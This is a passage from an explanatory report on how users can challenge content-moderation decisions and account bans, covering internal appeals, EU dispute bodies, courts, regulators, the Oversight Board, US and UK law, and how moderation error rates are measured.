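Article 17 of the Digital Services Act is broader than the GDPR because it also covers small penalties and human decisions, and it requires platforms to explain a decision without being asked. Under the GDPR, people can get a fuller explanation of how the software reached its decision, but in practice they usually have to ask for it. Mekić could ask only because other users had noticed that he was missing.

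## How internal appeals work and why they often fail

An internal appeal, which EU law calls an internal complaint, is a user's request that a service review its own decision. It should be the easiest way to correct a classifier's mistake, because the user often has information the classifier lacked, such as why a photograph was taken or that a stranger had hijacked the account. That information helps only if the user can submit it and someone considers it.

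### From the notice to the deletion date

Camille Hanson and her husband teach English from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts that had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception, The Next Web reports in its summary of the New York Times investigation. Meta didn't identify the offending post, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. Because the couple sells lessons, the fraud label could have referred to an advertisement or a payment link, or to nothing they had posted, and Hanson had to appeal without knowing which.

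Once notified, a user needs a working way to appeal. Hanson had one, but Fran Soza Martínez, the journalist in Berlin, did not. He followed the appeal link in Meta's email and reached a page saying that Meta was reviewing his documents, Stroebele Romero reports, although he hadn't submitted any. Other people never get the messages, because they lost their email along with the account, as Mark did with Google, or because a hijacker changed the contact address. In May 2026 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom and several LGBTQIA+ organisations sent Meta a formal demand, accusing it of breaking the law by blocking accounts without proper reasons or a chance to challenge the decision (Bits of Freedom, *Letter to Meta*, 2026).

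Once the user submits the appeal, a person, a model or both review it, and the user rarely learns which. Hanson waited a week for her answer, so a person may have looked at her case. Jasmine Ault of Toronto appealed after Meta shut down her Facebook and Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. Within minutes, she learned that Meta had closed her case and wouldn't let her appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by CBC News and The Canadian Press. A person is much less likely to have reviewed her case, because nobody could have read much of her 20-year-old Facebook profile in that time.

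Meta rejected Hanson's appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." In the same message, it said it would permanently delete all her information. Deletion makes losing an account different from losing a post, because if a court or regulator later finds the ban wrong, the company can reopen the account but can't return the messages and photographs it has erased.

| User | Reason Meta gave | What happened to the appeal |
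|---|---|---|
| Camille Hanson, Portugal | Fraud and deception | Refused after a week, with no second review |
| Jasmine Ault, Toronto | The account "doesn't follow our rules" | Closed within minutes, with no second appeal |
| Fran Soza Martínez, Berlin | Nothing specific | The page showed a review of documents he had never sent |
| PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform in Hamburg | Nothing explicit | Failed, and Meta disabled the account permanently a few months later |

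Neither The Next Web nor Notebookcheck reports whether Hanson got her accounts back. Some others in the investigation got reversals that came late, as Athenia Rodney's did, or didn't last. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned him again within days over copyright, and then reinstated him.

All these people took their complaints to journalists or campaigners, so their cases show how an appeal can fail but not how often it does.

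### What EU law requires

Article 20 of the DSA sets minimum standards for appeals on online platforms, though it exempts most small companies. Users have at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge (text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*), starting on the day the platform informs them of its decision (copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The system must be easy to use and allow "adequately substantiated complaints", which the platform must handle in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way.

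If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Either way, it must give the user its decision with reasons and say that they can go to a dispute body. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform can't fully automate them.

Article 20 covers Hanson, who works from Portugal, but not Ault in Canada. Under the article, Meta could refuse Hanson a second internal review but had to give her a reasoned answer, which probably required identifying what she had done.

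Three parts of the article leave platforms room for argument:

- "Timely" has no number attached. A week and three months could both qualify.
- "Not solely" automated doesn't settle how much a person must do. One reviewer might decide each case afresh, while another approves a batch of refusals drafted by a model. The Amsterdam judge in Danny Mekić's case required more than a rubber stamp, but that ruling interpreted the GDPR, and courts may read the DSA differently.
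- The right to complain applies when a platform acts because of information the user provided. A ban based on suspicious logins, or on a supposed link to a stranger's account, fits that wording less neatly than a ban over a post.

### Appeals without reasons or evidence

The European Commission opened an investigation of Meta under the DSA in April 2024. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta doesn't let users effectively challenge moderation decisions on Facebook or Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The appeal tools didn't accept explanations or evidence, according to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*. For example, someone whose page Meta had blocked couldn't attach a document to prove that the page was theirs.

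An appeal of this kind gives the reviewer nothing new, so it is unlikely to correct a mistake that came from missing context.

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's offer to change its tools legally binding. Meta has four months to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, so the deadline is the end of March 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta will add a text box where users can explain their complaint and will let them attach up to three files. Most of the other commitments concern people who report illegal content, who will reach the form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

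The change would help some people a great deal. A father could attach the clinic's request for photographs, and the owner of a hijacked account could attach the email about a password change they never made. Hanson would gain less, because she still wouldn't know which post to explain in the text box. And an explanation may not be enough, as Mark's appeal to Google showed.

Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that a text box and attachments will be enough to overturn questionable bans. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, told her that the group had recorded more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries. Account holders described their attempts to get redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what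 part automation will play, and she wants the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

The commitments spared Meta a possible fine and ended the part of the investigation that dealt with appeals. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing that part doesn't mean it found Meta compliant with all the relevant rules, and that it could open new proceedings. As of early December 2026, the Commission had no open proceedings against Meta on content moderation or complaints.

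### When the same judgment comes twice

If a company sends an appeal to the model that made the original decision, with the same post and the same rule, the model will almost always give the same answer. Retraining it first would change little. If appeals against the decisions of one of Gomez and colleagues' retrained classifiers went to another, roughly one decision in 12 would change, in either direction, for reasons unrelated to the post.

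A second model is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a classifier has wrongly removed 1,000 posts, a second model that classifies 90% of them correctly would restore 900. If the second model made the same mistake as the first on half of the posts and classified 90% of the rest correctly, it would restore 450. A company can estimate how often the two models make the same mistakes by having people label a sample of disputed posts without seeing either model's decisions.

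Meta didn't answer when Stroebele Romero asked how an appeal can work if the automated system that imposed the ban also decides the appeal, and whether the company guarantees human oversight.

Even separate systems can come to share mistakes. Meta trained the language models it uses for moderation partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to Heise. Appeals are a reasonable source of training data because they contain many of the cases that earlier software got wrong. But if those reviewers tended to accept the earlier software's decisions, the new models will have learned its mistakes as if they were human judgments. As fewer people decide appeals, Meta also has fewer new human decisions that could reveal the problem.

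### Reviewers who defer to the machine

People tend to trust a computer's suggestion even when they could see that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms. For each scan, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, then rated how suspicious the scan looked on a standard scale. The researchers had deliberately made some of the supposed AI ratings wrong.

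| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time.

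The radiologists' percentages come from a five-step medical scale, so they don't transfer directly to content moderators reviewing bans. But moderators often have less training and much less time. Someone who handles 400 posts in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. Appeal reviewers also know that the system has already found a violation. If they did only as well as the most experienced radiologists, they would uphold more than half of the wrongful bans they reviewed.

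Outsiders can't easily tell whether reviewers agree with the software because they defer to it or because they lack evidence. Either could explain why Google's reviewers agreed with its software about Mark's photographs. A company can separate the two causes by hiding the original verdict from some reviewers and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who see it. It can also add banned accounts already known to be innocent to the queue and count how many of the bans reviewers uphold.

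### What Meta wants AI to do in appeals

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would use AI for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. People would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police (Meta, 2026). The Next Web describes the same plan as having AI handle appeals.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Meta's promise covers appeals about accounts but doesn't mention appeals about individual posts, which are probably far more common. "A key role" could also mean setting the policy or checking a sample of cases, rather than deciding each one. In the EU, Article 20 would still prohibit fully automated decisions in both kinds of appeal.

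Meta launched an AI support assistant at the same time. It can reset passwords, and Meta says it will help people see why their content was removed, how to appeal and what happens next. It typically answers in under five seconds, and most people who gave feedback reported a good experience. Those figures cover every kind of request, including changes to settings, which are much easier to handle satisfactorily than lost accounts. Ault could reach only chatbots, which couldn't solve her problem. When The Canadian Press asked Meta about her case, the company pointed to a blog post that included news of the assistant.

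A support chatbot must be able to restore accounts to help people who have wrongly lost theirs, but that ability also makes it a target for thieves, as the hijackings through Meta's support chatbot showed.

Meanwhile, fewer people are available to help. The Next Web reports that Meta has laid off thousands of staff since the announcement, including people who did this work. According to Harrison Dupré, employees told the Guardian that some remaining teams have half or two thirds of their former staff. They also said that wrongly moderated users now find it harder to get a decision fixed, even if they know someone at the company.

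Meta replied that users can appeal decisions they think are wrong. It claims that the new systems make fewer mistakes than people, but that claim is about the original decisions and doesn't show how well people or models judge appeals. Meta also said that older tools made the bans in the New York Times investigation, which doesn't explain who or what then refused Hanson's appeal.

### Paid support and private contacts

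Some users pay to reach a person. Ann Austin, who founded PRAZZLE Arts, bought Meta Verified subscriptions for Instagram and Facebook only because they promise human support. She spoke to someone once, but that person couldn't help. Austin told Stroebele Romero that the work of thousands of people disappeared with the account, and that some festivals stopped replying because they doubted that the platform was stable. In June 2026, the Oversight Board found that Meta Verified does little to help suspended users, according to Notebookcheck.

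A subscription that includes access to support staff can help a user appeal only if the staff have the authority to reopen the case or can pass it to someone who does.

EFF collected nearly 100 stories from clinics, researchers and others whose posts about reproductive health had disappeared or lost reach on social media. EFF's *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* (2026) reports that in several cases Meta restored the account only after press attention or help from a personal contact at the company. EFF judged that the posts in almost all the cases it reviewed hadn't broken the platform's rules. These included posts from a hotline that explained how to get abortion medication legally, which Meta had apparently confused with selling drugs.

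Restorations of this kind suggest that many of these cases weren't hard to decide once someone with authority looked at them. These restorations also favour people with an audience or connections, and that is a poor way to choose which mistakes to correct.

### What campaigners ask for

Digital-rights groups and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for content moderation, and expanded them in 2021. Under the principles, the person reviewing an appeal should have taken no part in the original decision and should know the language and cultural context of the post. Users should be able to add information, follow the progress of their case and get an explanation of the result. Companies should also consider faster appeals when timing matters, as it did for the No Kings organisers during their afternoon of protests.

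EFF quotes another of the principles, which applies before anyone appeals. Companies should use automation to remove posts or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy.

In July 2026, EFF made eight recommendations, including that human moderators should decide appeals promptly and consider the context users provide. A month later, it repeated five demands to Meta: clear rules, consistent enforcement, real explanations, an appeals system that works without inside contacts, and more human review, particularly for health information and political expression.

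EFF's position on human moderators is stricter than Article 20, which lets software take part in a decision as long as it doesn't decide alone. Requiring a human decision could produce more wrong answers if Meta's models also made fewer mistakes than people on appeals. But appeals are unusual cases in which the company has already acted and the user disputes the result, often because of something the post itself doesn't show. A company could test this by giving the same appeals, with the users' evidence attached, to people and to a model, and having an expert panel judge which decisions were right.

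A compromise would let software grant appeals but require a person to refuse them. Innocent users would get their posts back sooner, but spammers could exploit any weakness in the software. Article 20, read literally, bars automatic reversals as well as automatic refusals.

### Whether companies can afford human review

Appeals often succeed despite the failures described above. In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That 30% isn't the platforms' error rate, because most people never appeal. Success rates also vary widely, and appeals against Meta's decisions on child abuse material in EU messages rarely succeed.

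Spread evenly over two years, 165 million appeals come to 82.5 million a year. If each took five minutes to review, a year's appeals would take 6.9 million hours. A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year, so the platforms would need roughly 4,000 reviewers between them. At €50,000 per reviewer a year, including overheads, that would cost about €200 million a year.

| Time per appeal | Full-time reviewers | Cost per year | Cost per appeal |
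|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 800 | €40 million | €0.49 |
| 5 minutes | 4,000 | €200 million | €2.45 |
| 15 minutes | 12,000 | €610 million | €7.35 |
| 30 minutes | 24,000 | €1.2 billion | €14.71 |

Few appeals need 30 minutes. If one in 20 concerned a disabled account and got 30 minutes, and the rest got five minutes each, about 5,000 reviewers would be enough. Platforms already employ some people for this work, so the extra cost would be less than that of hiring 5,000 reviewers.

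For comparison, Meta expects to save billions a year by replacing human moderation with language models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputes that the change is about cost. If the reported figure is right, a fraction of Meta's savings would pay for a person to spend five minutes on every appeal in the EU, against any platform.

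If better forms and clearer notices raised the appeal rate from 3% (about YouTube's level in 2020) to 10%, platforms would need more than 13,000 reviewers instead of 4,000. Spammers can also file appeals automatically, and platforms would need to limit these without shutting out real users. Covering the rest of the world might take ten times as many reviewers as the EU does. Even then, at European wages, spending five minutes on each appeal would cost around €2 billion a year, shared among all the platforms.

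Human review of everything people post is unaffordable, but large platforms can't credibly say the same about human review of appeals. A medium-sized service that gets a dozen appeals a month in Estonian and has nobody who reads the language can make that argument more credibly.

Paying for reviewers' time also doesn't stop them from deferring to the software. If they see its verdict first and defer to it as the experienced radiologists did, 4,000 reviewers would leave more than half of the wrongful decisions in place. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided would cost very little.

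## What dispute bodies, courts and regulators can correct

When a company rejects an appeal, the user can sometimes take the case to someone outside the company. These routes differ in what they cost, what the reviewer sees and whether the company has to follow the decision.

| Route | Who may use it | Cost to the user | Time | What the reviewer sees | Whether the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
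| EU dispute body | People and organisations in the EU | Free in practice | 90 days, or up to 180 in complex cases | What the user and the platform send | No |
| Court in the EU | Anyone with a legal claim | Court fees and often a lawyer | Months or years | Evidence from both sides, including records it orders the company to produce | Yes |
| Oversight Board | Users of Meta's platforms, about posts but not bans | Free | Months, if the Board picks the case | The post, the user's statement and Meta's answers to questions | Yes, for the post |
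| American small claims court | Anyone with a small claim | $30–75 in California | Usually a few months | What both sides bring to a short hearing | Yes, but usually only for money |
| Regulator | Anyone may complain | Free | No fixed deadline | Internal company records, if it investigates | Its orders bind the company but rarely settle one user's case |

### Dispute bodies in the EU

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a platform's decision to a dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* covers people whose posts or accounts a platform has restricted, and people whose reports it has rejected. They choose the body and can still go to court at any stage. Both sides must engage "in good faith", but the body can't impose a settlement. It has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech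 regulator CTU's page *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*.

A user's choice of dispute body depends on the platform, the language and the type of dispute. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine. One, in Hungary, takes all types of dispute, but only in Hungarian. Another, in Germany, started with services such as YouTube, Reddit and Tinder. None offers to settle disputes in Danish, Estonian, Finnish or Swedish.

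The European Commission reports that dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. Users filed roughly 23,000 internal appeals for every dispute, assuming the Commission's two-year total of appeals was spread evenly over time.

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, has since grown quickly. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible. Decisions took 65 days on average.

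The Centre first asks the platform for the disputed content. Its reviewers then decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. When they call a decision wrong, they mean that the platform did not follow those policies, and the law may not be relevant.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Share in which the platform was wrong |
|---|---|---|
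| Post left up after someone reported it | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All types | 2,907 | 59% |

The overall figure of 59% mostly reflects violations that platforms missed. For people who were punished, the relevant figures are 52% for posts and 35% for accounts. Among removed posts, the Centre disagreed with platforms most often about restricted goods and services (65 of 100 decisions). It disagreed with 48% of removals for nudity and 45% for hate speech.

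### Winning by default

Most of the Centre's decisions don't appear in that table. In 7,378 of about 10,300 cases, or 72%, the platform didn't send the content within 30 days, and the Centre decided for the user by default. If the Centre counted these as overturned decisions, its overturn rate would be 88%, but a default decision doesn't show that the platform's original decision was wrong.

People who have lost accounts are the worst affected. They sent the Centre over 14,000 requests, and more than 5,000 were eligible. The Centre saw the relevant content in fewer than 150 of the eligible cases, and found for the user in about 50. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post, or sent only the user's profile bio. Some argued that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeated violations,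 which the Centre says is incorrect.

The Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. This works if one post caused the ban, as when TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out the Centre's decision. But the Centre can't tell from one post whether four earlier strikes were correct, and a ban for suspicious logins may not involve a post. Reviewing those cases requires the account's full record.

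The Centre also rejects cases involving hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or CSAM. It would therefore not help a father like Mark, whom Google wrongly accused over medical photographs, even if he lived in the EU.

Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a free service that opened in September, covers accounts suspended when the platform's stated reason is illegal content. This may exclude most bans, because platforms usually cite their own rules. The European Commission says that in the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's terms rather than removing content reported as illegal.

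Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, more than in its earlier figures. The Centre still has trouble getting content from platforms. It asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two, though it reports some improvement in what Meta sends about suspended accounts.

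When reviewers could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 74% of the time, up from 59%. The two reporting periods overlap by six months, so the change in recent cases was probably larger. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports nearly 5,000 reviewed decisions. Just over 1,000 of them concerned scam posts that platforms had left up, and the Centre found violations in 86% of those. Without those cases, the rate would still be about 71%, so scams explain only a small part of the rise.

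### Whether platforms obey

A user who wins still depends on the platform to carry out the decision. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

Nobody knows how typical this is, because platforms don't consistently tell the Centre what they do with its decisions. The Centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three campaign groups had reported, mostly for hate speech, and knows of only a handful that they carried out. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that the platforms rejected or ignored the rest. These cases were requests to take posts down, and platforms may be more willing to restore a post than to remove one.

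In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) argues that even non-binding decisions push platforms to reconsider and help reveal recurring problems. Hughes runs the Centre and has an interest in its success, but the claim about recurring problems is plausible. Someone with hundreds of similar decisions can show a regulator a pattern that no single user could see, although this doesn't help a user whose account stays closed.

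### What these cases can and can't show

As with internal appeals, users choose which decisions to dispute, so the overturn rate doesn't measure how often a platform makes mistakes. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, the first making 10,000 mistakes and the second 100,000. On both, users take one in 100 wrongful removals to a dispute body. They also dispute one in 10,000 correct removals on the first platform and one in 1,000 on the second. The first platform then faces 100 justified disputes and 99 unjustified ones, and the second faces 1,000 and 900. A perfect reviewer would overturn about half the disputes on each platform, although the second makes ten times as many mistakes.

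The three campaign groups supplied about half of the reviewed disputes over posts left up, so the 63% partly reflects what they chose to look for.

These cases prove that particular mistakes happened and show where to look for more. If reviewers keep restoring posts about legal medicines, for example, the platform should check a random sample of removals made under the same rule. A platform's failure to provide the disputed content is also useful evidence, because a platform that can't find the post behind a ban would have trouble reviewing that ban properly.

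### Who should pay

There are now eleven dispute bodies. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this arrangement rewards quantity over quality. They base their argument partly on a laboratory game that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019, in which outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate. Users in the game paid a fee, refunded only if they won, and the reviewer's decision was binding. The DSA, by contrast, made decisions non-binding and user fees optional.

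Competition then removed the fees, because users can choose any suitable dispute body and those that charge lose cases to free ones. An Italian body dropped a planned €10 fee, and Hungary abolished a fee of about the same size in March 2026.

The three authors work with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which represents the companies that pay for these disputes, but the incentive they describe is real. A body paid for each case benefits from more cases, and one known for siding with users might attract more. A small refundable fee would discourage careless complaints, but it would also deter people who have lost one harmless post. It would be hard to justify while most successful users win by default and may get nothing for it.

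The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study for the European Commission published on 13 November 2026, reached the more moderate conclusion that the system works but is still developing. It examines problems with eligibility, fees, the exchange of case information, the implementation of decisions, and what platforms tell users about dispute bodies. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are now discussing common standards.

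### Courts and regulators in the EU

Unlike dispute bodies, which can only make recommendations, courts can issue binding orders. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against Facebook over deleted posts and suspended accounts. It held that Facebook's terms had to commit the company to telling users about a planned suspension beforehand and about a removal at least afterwards, and to giving them a reason, a chance to respond and a new decision. The ruling affected Facebook's terms for every German user, which no dispute body could have done.

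Challenging a moderation decision takes time and effort. Danny Mekić's dispute with X over a five-day restriction was still in court two and a half years later.

Users can instead complain free of charge to the national regulator responsible for the DSA. A German user would complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency. If the platform has its European headquarters in Dublin, as Meta, TikTok, Google and X do, the agency passes the complaint to Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. X argued in the High Court that the Irish regulator was exceeding its powers in how it handled users' complaints, but lost in October, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

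Regulators mostly look for failures that affect many users. They can demand internal records and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but they don't hear appeals over individual posts. The European Commission has the same powers over the largest platforms. Its binding agreement with Meta, which The Brussels Times reported in November, should improve the appeal form for everyone in the EU, but it doesn't settle whether any particular ban was right.

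### The Oversight Board's first account case

Once Meta's users have used up its own appeals, they can ask the Oversight Board to review a decision about a post, but not a ban. The Board chooses a small number of cases. Meta has to carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but the Board's wider recommendations are advisory.

*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), decided on 4 June, was the Oversight Board's first case about a disabled account. Meta referred the case, which concerns a popular Instagram account, as a pilot. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Another called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. Meta also referred a post with an anti-gay slur and a photograph of a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, with a call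 for their deportation.

The journalist got help only because she knew people at Meta. After her first complaint, the company removed the sexual insult and gave the account a strike. It identified the two threats only in a second review, and then disabled the account and others linked to the same user. The account had been close to the number of strikes that triggers an automatic ban.

The Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts. It considered the bullseyes credible threats to shoot the journalist, and found nothing in either post to justify leaving it up. The user had also ignored many warnings. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live. Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules, so it has no penalty between losing live video and losing the account. The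 Board suggested making accounts read-only for a set period.

Meta's explanations of its penalties also contradict each other. A 30-day ban on creating content comes after five strikes according to one page and after ten according to another.

The same case involved a dangerous false negative but also drew hundreds of complaints about false positives. Many of the more than 750 public comments came from people who said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation although they had posted nothing remotely like it. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, or that paid support hadn't helped. The Board didn't investigate these complaints individually, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment, but the comments match complaints the Board has received for years.

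The Board set out five principles for social media companies:

- Publish clear and complete rules on what leads to a permanent ban, including the number of strikes.
- Tell users in detail why they were banned, including any role played by automation or a government request, and let them see this after losing the account.
- Share information between companies about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
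- Provide fair appeals in which users can give written reasons, with priority for human review in borderline cases.
- Report how many accounts each rule closes, with figures by region and language.

The principle on appeals deals with the problem most directly. The Board says an appeal isn't effective if it sends a case through the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". It is especially concerned about bans after a single violation, where one mistake means the user loses the whole account. The principle on sharing information could protect people from someone who threatens them on several platforms. It could also spread a false accusation between companies, so they would need a way to withdraw mistaken warnings.

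The case was a poor test of wrongful bans because Meta chose it, the threats were clear, and the Board heard from the journalist but not from the banned user. McConnell, a member of the Board, acknowledges in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board still has no mandate to accept account cases. She describes a "constant drumbeat" of messages from users desperate to find a human being who will listen.

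SMEX, a digital-rights group that works in West Asia and North Africa, welcomed the decision and wants Meta to offer an appeal for every violation. It also wants different people to review the appeal and the original decision.

The Board made no formal recommendations in this pilot, but it expects to make them in later account cases. Before the ruling, Meta predicted in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the review would bring greater transparency. The clearest change since then is the new appeal form for EU users, which will accept written reasons, as the Board wanted. However, Meta agreed to the form to settle the Commission's investigation.

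### The United States

American federal law gives banned users no general right to a reason, an appeal or outside review, and it makes suing difficult. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Courts usually regard removing a post or closing an account as a publisher's choice, so they dismiss the case. The section also protects services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable.

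Claims that a company broke a promise have a better chance. In 2024 a federal appeals court let users sue Meta for allegedly breaking a promise in its terms to act against scam advertisements. A banned user could try a similar argument, but companies rarely promise to keep an account open. Meta's terms also limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid it in the past year, whichever is more.

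The First Amendment doesn't help banned users either, because it restricts the government, not private companies. It can also protect the platform. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts for a feed, much as a newspaper editor does.

That case concerned laws in Texas and Florida that would have given users some of the rights the DSA gives Europeans. The Texas law requires platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users to explain removals, allow an appeal and answer complaints within 14 days, not counting weekends. Florida's law requires a "thorough rationale" within seven days. One appeals court accepted the Texas requirements, while another found that Florida's would probably burden platforms too heavily. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings and told the lower courts to analyse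 the laws more fully.

Both laws also tried to limit what platforms may remove, which is harder to defend than a duty to explain. A law that required only an explanation and an appeal would leave the final decision to the platform. Platforms could still object that having to explain millions of removals would discourage them from moderating at all.

Congress has given stronger legal protection to people who want something taken down. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. These requirements took effect in May 2026. They address a serious harm, since such images spread quickly and victims previously had to plead with each site.

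But the Act gives the person who posted the image no right to object, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. A company risks a penalty for wrongly refusing a request but almost nothing for wrongly granting one. American copyright law is more balanced because it lets an uploader send a counter-notice, after which the service generally has to restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues.

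Some users have found small claims courts useful. In 2024 the technology site Engadget interviewed five people who had sued Meta in such courts in four states. Three recovered at least one account. In California an individual can claim up to $12,500 without a lawyer. These courts mainly award money and often can't order a company to reopen an account. But a lawsuit, like a journalist's enquiry, is a way to reach a person inside the company, because Meta's lawyers see the case and can have someone look at it. Five cases are too few to show how often this works.

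The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Take It Down Act and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2025 it asked the public to describe bans, shadow bans and similar treatment by technology companies. It doesn't resolve individual complaints, as Athenia Rodney of JuneteenthNY found. The FTC could more easily challenge a company that advertised human review and didn't provide it than one that misjudged a post, because the advertisement would be a false claim about a service.

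### Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to have a complaints procedure that is easy to use and leads to appropriate action. Users can complain if a service removes their post as illegal, or warns, suspends or bans them over such a post. They can also complain if detection software hides or removes their post in a way the terms of service don't allow. On services that children are likely to use, an adult can complain if an age check wrongly treats them as a child.

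Whether a platform must hear a complaint about a removal can depend on its reason for the removal. When TikTok took down Full Fact's video about misinformation, it cited its own rules on violent and criminal behaviour. The duty to hear complaints about illegal content wouldn't clearly cover that removal, but Article 20 of the DSA would cover it in the EU.

Once Ofcom has placed the largest services on a register, the Act also forbids them from removing posts or banning users except as their terms or the law allow. They must apply those terms consistently and offer a faster complaints procedure for journalism.

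Under Ofcom's codes of practice, a service that upholds an appeal should restore the post or account as far as it can. If similar mistakes keep occurring, it should correct its guidance to moderators, and it should take steps to stop its software from removing the same content again. This last measure would have helped the Discord users whom staff cleared but the software kept banned.

Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It collects complaints as evidence of wider failures but doesn't rule on individual ones. The Online Safety Act requires services to tell users that they can sue for breach of contract if a removal or ban breaks the terms of service, but those terms often give the company wide discretion. In England and Wales, the small claims procedure handles most claims of up to £10,000, with fees starting at £35.

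Britain has no equivalent of the EU's dispute bodies, but the Online Safety Act lets the government require the largest services to offer independent dispute resolution once Ofcom has reported on how well their complaints procedures work.

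## How error rates are measured and how published figures can be tested

Companies measure error rates mainly by having experts re-check a random sample of decisions or by counting the decisions they reversed after users appealed. Meta's precision figures come from samples, while its error ratio for child abuse material in EU messages comes from appeals. Figures from samples can be no more accurate than the experts' judgment, and figures from appeals depend on who appeals and what the company is willing to concede.

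### Checking a random sample

Precision is fairly cheap to estimate. The company draws a random sample of the posts it removed, and experts judge each one. If 910 of 1,000 sampled removals were correct, the estimate is 91%. The margin of error, with p as the estimate and n as the sample size, is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of removals, so a company with a billion removals needs about as many labels as one with a million to get the same margin.

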